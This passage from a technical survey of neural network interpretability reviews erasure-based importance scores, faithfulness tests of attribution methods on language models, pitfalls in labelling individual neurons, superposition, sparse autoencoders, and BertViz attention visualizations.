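When Li and colleagues ran their network on the second clause alone, they were already using a simple form of erasure. Jiwei Li and Dan Jurafsky developed this later the same year with Will Monroe. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, call the linear assumption behind saliency "overly strong". Their method sets one entry of a word vector or one hidden unit to zero, or deletes a word, and runs the trained network again. If $S(e) = -\log P(\text{correct label})$ for example $e$, and $S(e, \neg d)$ is the same quantity after erasing $d$, then the importance of $d$ is the average relative increase over the set of examples $E$:

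$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e, \neg d) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but reports harmful erasures as positive.)

Their clearest result concerns GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors, here with 50 entries each. They trained small networks to predict properties such as a word's part of speech or its prefix. Entry 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, entry 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over most of the remaining entries, and performance did not drop. Entries 31 and 26 were both correlated with how common a word is. Erasure had correctly identified what the first networks used, but the other entries contained enough information for retrained networks to do the tasks equally well.

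Redundancy inside a single network is harder to deal with. If two hidden units carry the same information, erasing either one alone may change nothing, so both will look unimportant. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that importance was spread more evenly across units in higher layers, where erasing any one unit did less damage. A low score for a unit in those layers is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use what the unit encodes.

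They also erased words from film reviews. The word "masterpiece" had an importance of 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, 32 for an LSTM and 3.3 for a standard recurrent network. They take such differences as evidence that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words. However, the formula divides by $S(e)$, which is tiny when the network is confident. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.54, the importance is about 60. A drop of the same size from 0.80 to 0.35 gives an importance of only 3.7. Some of the gap between the architectures may therefore reflect differences in confidence.

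Erasure is more convincing as a way to find mistakes. A word has negative importance when the network does better without it. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review, deleting "bonehead" helped the bidirectional LSTM, presumably because the network treated the word as an insult.

Deleting single words misses effects that depend on several words, so Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also trained a second network to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. Feng and colleagues showed how strong these interactions can be by repeatedly deleting the least important word from questions about a passage, as long as the model's answer stayed the same, and recomputing the heatmap each time. In one question, a single deletion changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least. Another question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money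 on?", was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

"Did" is an extreme example of the unfamiliar inputs that Zhao and colleagues warned deletion tends to create. Erasure may change the output because it removes useful information or because what remains is unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first classifier's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on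 such images. Retraining solves this problem, but the results then describe the new classifier instead of the one whose decisions needed explaining.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that the cause is unambiguous for a given trained model, because replacing part of the input changed the prediction. That is correct, but they also give a better version of the objection. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then erases each word by replacing it with a mask token. Every importance score depends on the classifier's output for the mask, which did not appear in training. The training data did not determine that output, so it depends largely on accidents such as the random initial parameters. The resulting heatmap therefore partly reflects chance,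 though people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

Their remedy is to include randomly erased inputs in training, with the original labels, so that the model learns how to handle them. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the same idea into a language model from the start. Their company's model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input. On standard benchmarks it comes within about 10% of the average of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This makes the effect of a missing word well defined for that model, but it doesn't help with the many models already trained in the usual way.

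### Tests on generative models

Most of the work above used classifiers. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on GPT-style models from the Llama and Mistral families. In one test they deleted words in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the answer flipped. In the reverse test they added words, most important first. A good method should flip the answer early in the first test and restore it early in the second. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2, and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage.

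| Method | Deletion, IMDb (higher is better) | Deletion, SST-2 | Deletion, BoolQ | Insertion, average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.152 |
| Input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.153 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.150 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.152 |
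| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.213 |

On both sets of reviews, saliency and integrated gradients were slightly worse than random scores at finding words whose deletion flips the answer. They did much better on BoolQ, and every method beat random scores at insertion. Integrated gradients had no clear advantage over plain saliency, despite its axioms. Value zeroing, which blanks out each token's representation inside the model and measures the effect, did best at deletion on average, but a deletion test favours it because it is a form of erasure. It also took 45 seconds per review, compared with 0.6 for saliency.

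Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Methods that assign higher scores keep more words and so preserve more of the prediction. On IMDb, random scores kept about 80 words on average and saliency about 21, and random scores did better. After Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, random scores did worse on average at preserving the prediction, and no single method was consistently best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, which is discouraging for heatmaps that highlight just a few.

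The result also depends on how tokens are erased. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested gradient and attention scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and counted how often these preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. When the other tokens were deleted, the chosen tokens won less than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Most of these involved gradients, which often favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Many of the 18 were only a few points below half, so "no better than chance" is a fairer description than "misleading". Some results reversed when they replaced the other tokens with ones from unrelated examples instead of deleting them. On a reasoning task, the win rate for one Llama model's attention scores fell from 86% to 43%. For a Qwen model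 on the same task, the two procedures gave win rates within a point of each other, at about 77%.

Longer texts cause further problems. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that gradient, integrated-gradient and attention scores get sharply worse on film reviews whose sentiment is spread over many words. And when a model writes several sentences of reasoning before it answers, part of the prompt's influence passes through those sentences, much as the autoencoder drew on words it had already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence as well as the direct influence. On two question-answering datasets, its scores beat direct prompt-to-answer scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The comparisons again relied on deleting text, this time whole sentences.

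## Whether a unit means what its activation picture suggests

Erasing a unit shows how much an output depends on it, but not what the unit stands for. Researchers usually infer that from pictures. A picture in which a unit's value is high on quotations is not enough to show that the model uses the unit to represent them. The unit might be low on quotations in other kinds of text, or high on many other things. Even if it tracks quotations perfectly, the rest of the model might ignore it, or use it for something that tends to appear alongside quotations.

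### One unit, four collections of text

A common way to label a unit is to run the model on a large collection of text, sort the sentences by the unit's value and read the top few. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this on each of four collections, totalling 624,712 sentences: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a marker placed before the text, which people often use as a summary of the sentence.

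Among the Quora questions, unit 221 activated most strongly on those about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the unit and had no reason to doubt it.

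To find out how common this was, annotators looked for a shared property in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
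| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction, which is a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights, is not a component of the model, yet its top sentences shared a pattern as often as a unit's did. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the unit itself is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections.

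Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a simple classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the shared topic changes with the collection. Unusual sentences strengthen the illusion. The most distant 1% of Quora questions took 48% of the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 units. But the illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 10%. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, one of whom recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets while another recorded 23 in 40.

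The units did carry some meaning, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from one group to the next. Within a single collection, they found such a trend for 23 to 30% of unit–word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. These trends extend over a unit's whole range of values, so a list of its top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

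They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The same advice applies to the recurrent networks discussed earlier. For example, LSTMVis found verb phrases that matched "has invited", but all of them came from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### How one unit can serve several features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for units with several meanings. It treats a network as representing features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Each feature has its own direction, and when the feature is present, the network adds some multiple of that direction to the activations. If there are more features than units, each feature cannot have its own unit, but features can share units by having overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

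They trained small networks to pass five features through two units and recover them on the other side. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Here is such a pentagon with invented labels:

| Feature present | Unit A | Unit B |
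|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A date | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Program code | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Legal language | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Song lyrics | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit B would activate most strongly on dates in an encyclopaedia, and on code in a collection of software that contained no dates. Labelling the unit "dates" or "code" would correctly describe its strongest activations in the text examined, but would be wrong as a description of the unit itself.

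The network can still distinguish the features by using both units. To score a feature, it multiplies the two activations by that feature's row in the table and adds the results. If only French text is present, French scores 1.00, dates and lyrics score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only French. But if French text and code appear together, the two activations are 0.19 and 0.59, which is the row for dates multiplied by 0.62. The same steps then leave only dates, so the network detects a date that isn't there and misses both the French and the code. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this pair appears in one input in 10,000, so representing three extra features may be worth the occasional mistake.

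Larger networks have much more room for superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their small networks resemble real ones. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the units. For example, two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to two units would each affect both units, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

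Whether a single unit is worth labelling also depends on where it is. Inside a transformer's feedforward network, a non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual entries. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Nothing similar singles out the entries of the vectors that pass between transformer layers, which Elhage and colleagues usually don't call neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested entries of this kind, which may be why the units did no better than random directions. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about neurons inside the feedforward networks.

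### The sentiment neuron

An LSTM's gates also act on each entry separately, so its units are more likely to each have a single meaning. The best-known example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's final state and noticed that one unit corresponded closely to sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

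The picture of the unit shows six reviews, coloured green where the unit's value was positive and red where it was negative. The reviews were drawn at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the picture shows the unit at its clearest.

Radford and colleagues provided better evidence by holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The samples included "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, which the researchers suggest may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They printed samples but did not count how often the intervention worked. Still, changing the unit changed the text in the way its label predicts, which an activation plot could not have shown.

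In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers with and without the unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies on four sets of reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
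| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the treebank, each using 100 random units, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. This refutes the claim that one number contains nearly all the information about sentiment. The neuron is still remarkable, since it took about 100 other units to match it.

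However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and never ran the language model without it. As with the GloVe entries in the erasure experiments, the result shows what the other units encode. It is consistent with the finding that the unit can steer the model's writing. The steering experiment doesn't show that the model relies on this unit alone when it writes an ordinary review.

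Another of their tests suggests a more accurate label. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review and used the classifier trained on all units. On the treebank, its accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review lost little accuracy. The test involved all the units, but the result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of "local" sentiment. If that description is right, the neuron's final value depends heavily on how a review ends.

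### Information a unit encodes and information the model uses

The sentiment experiments measured what a unit encodes in one way and what it does in another. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the two systematically, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. They wanted to know which of the 768 entries in a word's vector matter for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, and they ranked the entries in three ways:

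- The linear ranking trains a classifier to predict the property and sorts units by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve, and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves a classifier built on this assumption.
- The difference ranking uses no classifier. It averages each unit's value over, say, present-tense and past-tense words, and sorts units by the gap between the averages.

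To test whether the model used the chosen units, Antverg and Belinkov shifted them from one average towards the other. If $q_i(z)$ is unit $i$'s average for the present tense and $q_i(z')$ its average for the past, they changed its value $h_i$ to

$$h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is larger for units nearer the top of the ranking. They then checked which word the model predicted. Turning "makes" into "made" counted as a success, because only the tense had changed. Turning it into "prepared" did not.

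When researchers shifted the values of 50 units chosen by the difference ranking for Spanish gender, 37% of the predictions became the same word in the other gender. When they instead set 50 units from that ranking to zero, no predictions changed to the other gender's form and only 1% were wrong. In most of their tests, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 units to zero without increasing the number of errors. Setting units to zero would, alone, have suggested that the 50 units were unimportant. Two likely reasons for the small effect are that other units carry the same information and that zero is not the value that a word of the other gender would have produced.

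The Gaussian ranking was the best at finding small sets of units from which a classifier could predict a property. But the model depended less on those units than on the ones from the linear ranking. For English tense in the last layer, shifting 120 units from the Gaussian ranking changed the tense in 41% of predictions, while shifting 60 from the linear ranking changed it in 51%. So the units that best predict a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses most.

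Shifting only the top 30 units in the difference ranking changed 46%, but the test favours this ranking because each unit's shift is proportional to the gap that the ranking sorts by. At the reported setting, the top-ranked unit also moved by eight times the gap between the averages, so the model may have been responding to values it would rarely produce on its own.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, found a similar mismatch in five recent Qwen and Gemma models asked to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They ranked the entries of an attention head's output by how much erasing each one hurt the answer, then again by how well its value distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones. The two rankings agreed on the top entry in only one model. On an independent set of network records, detectors built from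 a single entry did worse than chance in three models, while detectors that used whole heads scored a genuine record above an unrelated text at least 97% of the time.

### Labels written by a language model

No one can read the top sentences for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 stretches of text together with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on further text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that they were worse than those written by people.

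About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these descriptions as claims that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive in one about Thursday, and active in one about the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict because it counts any value above zero as active. Still, the descriptions contain some information, since they averaged 0.56 on a combined measure when paired with their own neurons and scored zero when paired with random ones.

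Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad description can score well. The original score uses five excerpts on which the neuron is most active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

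Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons do what their written descriptions suggest. For example, if some neurons represent years, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran this kind of test on tasks that involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tense and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by their descriptions affected the answers about as much as random neurons, except that those described as responding to numbers had somewhat more effect. Neurons chosen by their activations on the relevant words had much larger effects. This was partly because the researchers used the test prompts to choose them, but it also suggests that the descriptions had lost useful information from the activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.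 The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer.

More recent methods can assign a neuron more than one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that each neuron encodes a single concept. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activating examples into separate meanings and revises the description of each. It reports better correlations with real activations in three open models. This should help with neurons like unit B in the pentagon, but correlation with activations still tests only what a neuron responds to, not what it does in the model.

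### Neurons or learned features

If features are directions, researchers could find the directions and draw those instead. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for this. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. In a common version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

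where the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so each input should activate only a few. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would turn two units into five entries, one for each feature. Researchers can then plot each entry, or list its top sentences, just as they would for a neuron.

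The main argument for these learned features is that they are easier to understand than neurons. In one early experiment, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a human rater who wasn't told which were which found the features much easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are still widely used. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variant, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, includes a set that Alibaba released in May 2026 for one of its Qwen models. But they produce a lot of features to examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders for every layer of a small Gemma model, which gives 425,984 features. For each pair of prompts it compared, about 10,700 to 31,100 of these features activated differently on the two prompts.

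In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for going back to neurons. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so the autoencoder's features miss some of what the model computes. A feature can also split into several or absorb part of another. A neuron's activation is an exact part of the model's computation, and plotting it requires no extra training.

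One study tested how few components Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". It kept the components with the highest attribution scores, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, similar to the number of autoencoder features required. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the feedforward network's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations inside it. Switching to those activations was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features when attribution scores came from integrated gradients, but a newer attribution method eliminated the difference.

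This is good evidence that neurons can describe a model's behaviour as compactly as learned features, at least for a simple grammatical task. It is weaker evidence that neurons are as readable, because a set of 200 neurons can reproduce a behaviour even if each one also does many other things. How readable neurons are also depends on the architecture. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which have many small feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few for each token. Their neurons are consistently less polysemantic than those of ordinary models, and the gap grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts.

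In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its derivative, and grouped neurons that were important for the same prompts unusually often. They then tested the groups on new prompts by erasing a group and, separately, by keeping it and erasing nearly everything else in the same feedforward layers.

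One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. On prompts ending in "an", erasing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, but erasing any one of them alone did almost nothing. When they kept the six, along with four neurons that are important for all kinds of text, and erased the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. The group is also selective, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an".

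Groups like this do not yet explain most predictions. At least one group accounted for the contribution of one or more layers on 10.3% of new prompts, and for twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the remaining computations may involve too many neurons at once, or that their search missed some groups. For feedforward layers, a small group that passes these tests is better to display than a single neuron, and it avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. For the vectors that pass between layers, whose individual entries have no special status, learned features remain the better choice, but their labels need the same checks on new text and the same interventions.

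## Drawing attention at the scale of the model, the head and the neuron

Researchers know what an attention weight is before they draw it, unlike a hidden unit, whose meaning they have to work out. They still have to find out what a head does across many texts and whether its weights matter for the output. A transformer also produces far more attention patterns than anyone can read one by one.

### From one grid to many heads

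The translation system in Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, produced only one table of weights per sentence. The paper shows this table as a greyscale grid, with a row for each French word the network wrote and a column for each English word it had read. The squares range from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, because the two languages mostly share a word order. For "European Economic Area" they run in the opposite direction, because the French phrase begins with "zone", the word for "Area". Anyone who reads both languages can check such a grid against the correct alignment. Three of the four printed grids came from randomly selected sentences, so they are reasonable evidence that the weights tend to follow the alignment.

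Bahdanau and colleagues also discussed "the man", which their network translated as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the word that follows. The network gave weight to both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'", and they took this to be how it selected the right form. They may be right, but a bidirectional recurrent network had produced the vector at each English position, so the vector at "the" already carried information about "man". The network might have produced "l'" with no weight on "man".

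Most attention in a transformer is between positions in the same text, where there is usually no correct alignment to compare it with, and every layer has several heads. In 2017 Llion Jones, one of the transformer's designers, built a display that lists the tokens in two columns and joins them with lines, using a different colour for each head so that one picture can show several. *The Illustrated Transformer*, an online tutorial, uses this display to show a strong connection from "it" to "The Animal", and explains that attention "baked" part of the representation of "The Animal" into the encoding of "it". That is a fair description of a weighted average, but claiming that the model had worked out what "it" refers to would need more evidence.

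### The three views of BertViz

In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) introduced BertViz, a tool that adapts Jones's display to BERT and GPT-2 and adds two views.

The head view is close to Jones's original. Lines run from the token whose vector the model is updating, on the left, to the tokens it averages over, on the right, and a heavier line means a larger weight. The user chooses a layer and one or more of its heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. Because BERT can take a pair of sentences as input, the user can also filter the view to show only the lines from one sentence to the other. On "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head connects each word to the word before it, and another spreads its weight roughly evenly over the earlier words, except the first.

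The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its grid has 384 thumbnails. The tokens are too small to read, but the shapes show where attention goes. Horizontal stripes mean that each token attends to itself, a triangle means that every token attends to the first one, and a cross-hatch means that attention runs between two sentences. Clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it. The printed example in Vig's paper has room for only 24 of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT.

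The neuron view shows how a head computes its attention weights. When the user selects a token, BertViz displays its query, the key of every token it can attend to, the entry-by-entry product of the query with each key, their dot product, and the softmax of the scaled dot products. Positive numbers are blue, negative numbers are orange, and larger magnitudes are more saturated. Each query and key in GPT-2 has 64 entries, but the example here uses a made-up head with four, applied to "the old dog barked". The selected token is "barked", and its query is (1, 4, −1, 0).

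| Token | Key | Query × key, entry by entry | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−3, 1, 1, 2) | (−3, 4, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| old | (−1, 1, 1, −2) | (−1, 4, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.087 |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 4, −1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.237 |
| barked | (3, 1, 1, −1) | (3, 4, −1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.644 |

The second column of products would be the most saturated, at 4 for every token. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the second neuron has no effect on these weights, and neither does the third. The fourth neuron's keys vary from token to token, but its query value is zero, so its products are all zero. The first neuron therefore produces the whole pattern. In a neuron view, products that vary from token to token are more informative than products that are only strongly coloured.

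The products add up exactly to the score, so the neuron view does not need the kind of approximation that saliency does. However, it shows nothing after the softmax. None of the three views shows the value vectors, and Vig lists adding them as future work. BertViz would therefore not have shown why "the" contributed so much in the earlier example of "the river flooded".

### A fading head, a pair of sentences and a nurse

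Vig gives an example use for each view. For the neuron view, he examined a GPT-2 head whose weights fade with distance from the selected word, as they do in the table. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so he inferred that the head largely ignores the text's content. Similar queries don't show that, because the keys could still vary with the words. His better evidence was a handful of neurons whose products shrank as the distance grew. Those neurons account for most of the fading in the sentence he drew, but he drew only one sentence.

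Vig then suggested, but did not test, that altering these neurons could control how quickly the weights fade, perhaps letting GPT-2 attend further back in a scientific text than in a children's story. In the table, halving the first entry of the query raises the weight on "the" from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers the weight on "barked" from 0.64 to 0.46. The arithmetic guarantees an effect of this sort on the weights, but not a useful effect on the text GPT-2 writes, which also depends on 143 other heads and on the feedforward networks.

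We also have no reason to expect other heads to be this readable. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every dot product unchanged, so a model with identical attention weights could spread the fading over all 64 entries. Queries and keys lack what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis.

Vig's example for the model view is paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. He gave BERT "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug" and looked for cross-hatched thumbnails, which mark heads that connect the two sentences. Someone studying paraphrases might want to examine these heads first. This works as a way to search 144 patterns, but the BERT model he used had not been trained to detect paraphrases, so it made no decision about them to explain. A head that connects matching words would also connect "the dog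 bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which share all their words but mean different things.

In the best-known example, which uses the head view, Vig had GPT-2 continue the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". After "She", the model generated "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'", which sounds like the nurse answering. After "He", it generated "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which sounds like the doctor. Vig then found a head that seemed to connect pronouns with the people they refer to. From "She" it put a large weight on "nurse", and from "He" it put more on "doctor".

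The two inputs differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must have changed the weights. The picture is therefore good evidence that the head's weights depend on gender in this sentence. It is weaker evidence of a general bias, for which Vig would have needed many occupations and sentences, including some with the nurse asking the doctor. It also doesn't show whether the head affected the continuations, since the pronoun could have changed the weights and the text separately. Vig and others later investigated the causes of gender bias by intervening in the model.

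Vig became more cautious during 2019. In an earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), he wrote that attention can help interpret "a model's decisions", and that the nurse example suggests the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". He omitted both phrases from the later version. He also conceded there that attention may be of limited value in explaining individual predictions, citing a critical paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace.

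### Counting over a corpus

Researchers need to measure a head's attention on many sentences before they can claim that it follows a general pattern. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured attention in the small GPT-2 on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They left out the weight on each sentence's first token, which many heads seem to attend to by default.

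One head placed 43% of its total attention weight on nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. Thirteen of the 16 parts of speech received more than twice their average share from at least one head.

They also measured how closely the weights follow grammar. A dependency relation is a direct grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its object. If $\text{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 when tokens $i$ and $j$ have such a link and 0 otherwise, a head's dependency alignment is

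$$\frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,\text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

where both sums run over every pair of tokens in every sentence. The head with the highest score, 0.42, simply puts its weight on the previous token. Vig and Belinkov confirmed this with a measure of how much a head's weights vary from one sentence to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. This head scored 0.004, the lowest of all, so its pattern is almost the same whatever the text. It comes top because neighbouring words in the corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically linked. At a distance of five tokens the chance is 7%, and at ten it is 2%.

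Vig and Belinkov found that attention aligns with grammar most strongly in the middle layers, and they note that this fits earlier studies that used classifiers to look for grammar inside models. But the layers with the highest alignment also had the shortest average distance between connected tokens, and across all heads the two quantities had a correlation of −0.73. Their graph compares the heads with the proportion of all token pairs that are linked, a baseline that doesn't account for distance. Some of the apparent grammar in the middle layers may therefore be just a preference for nearby words.

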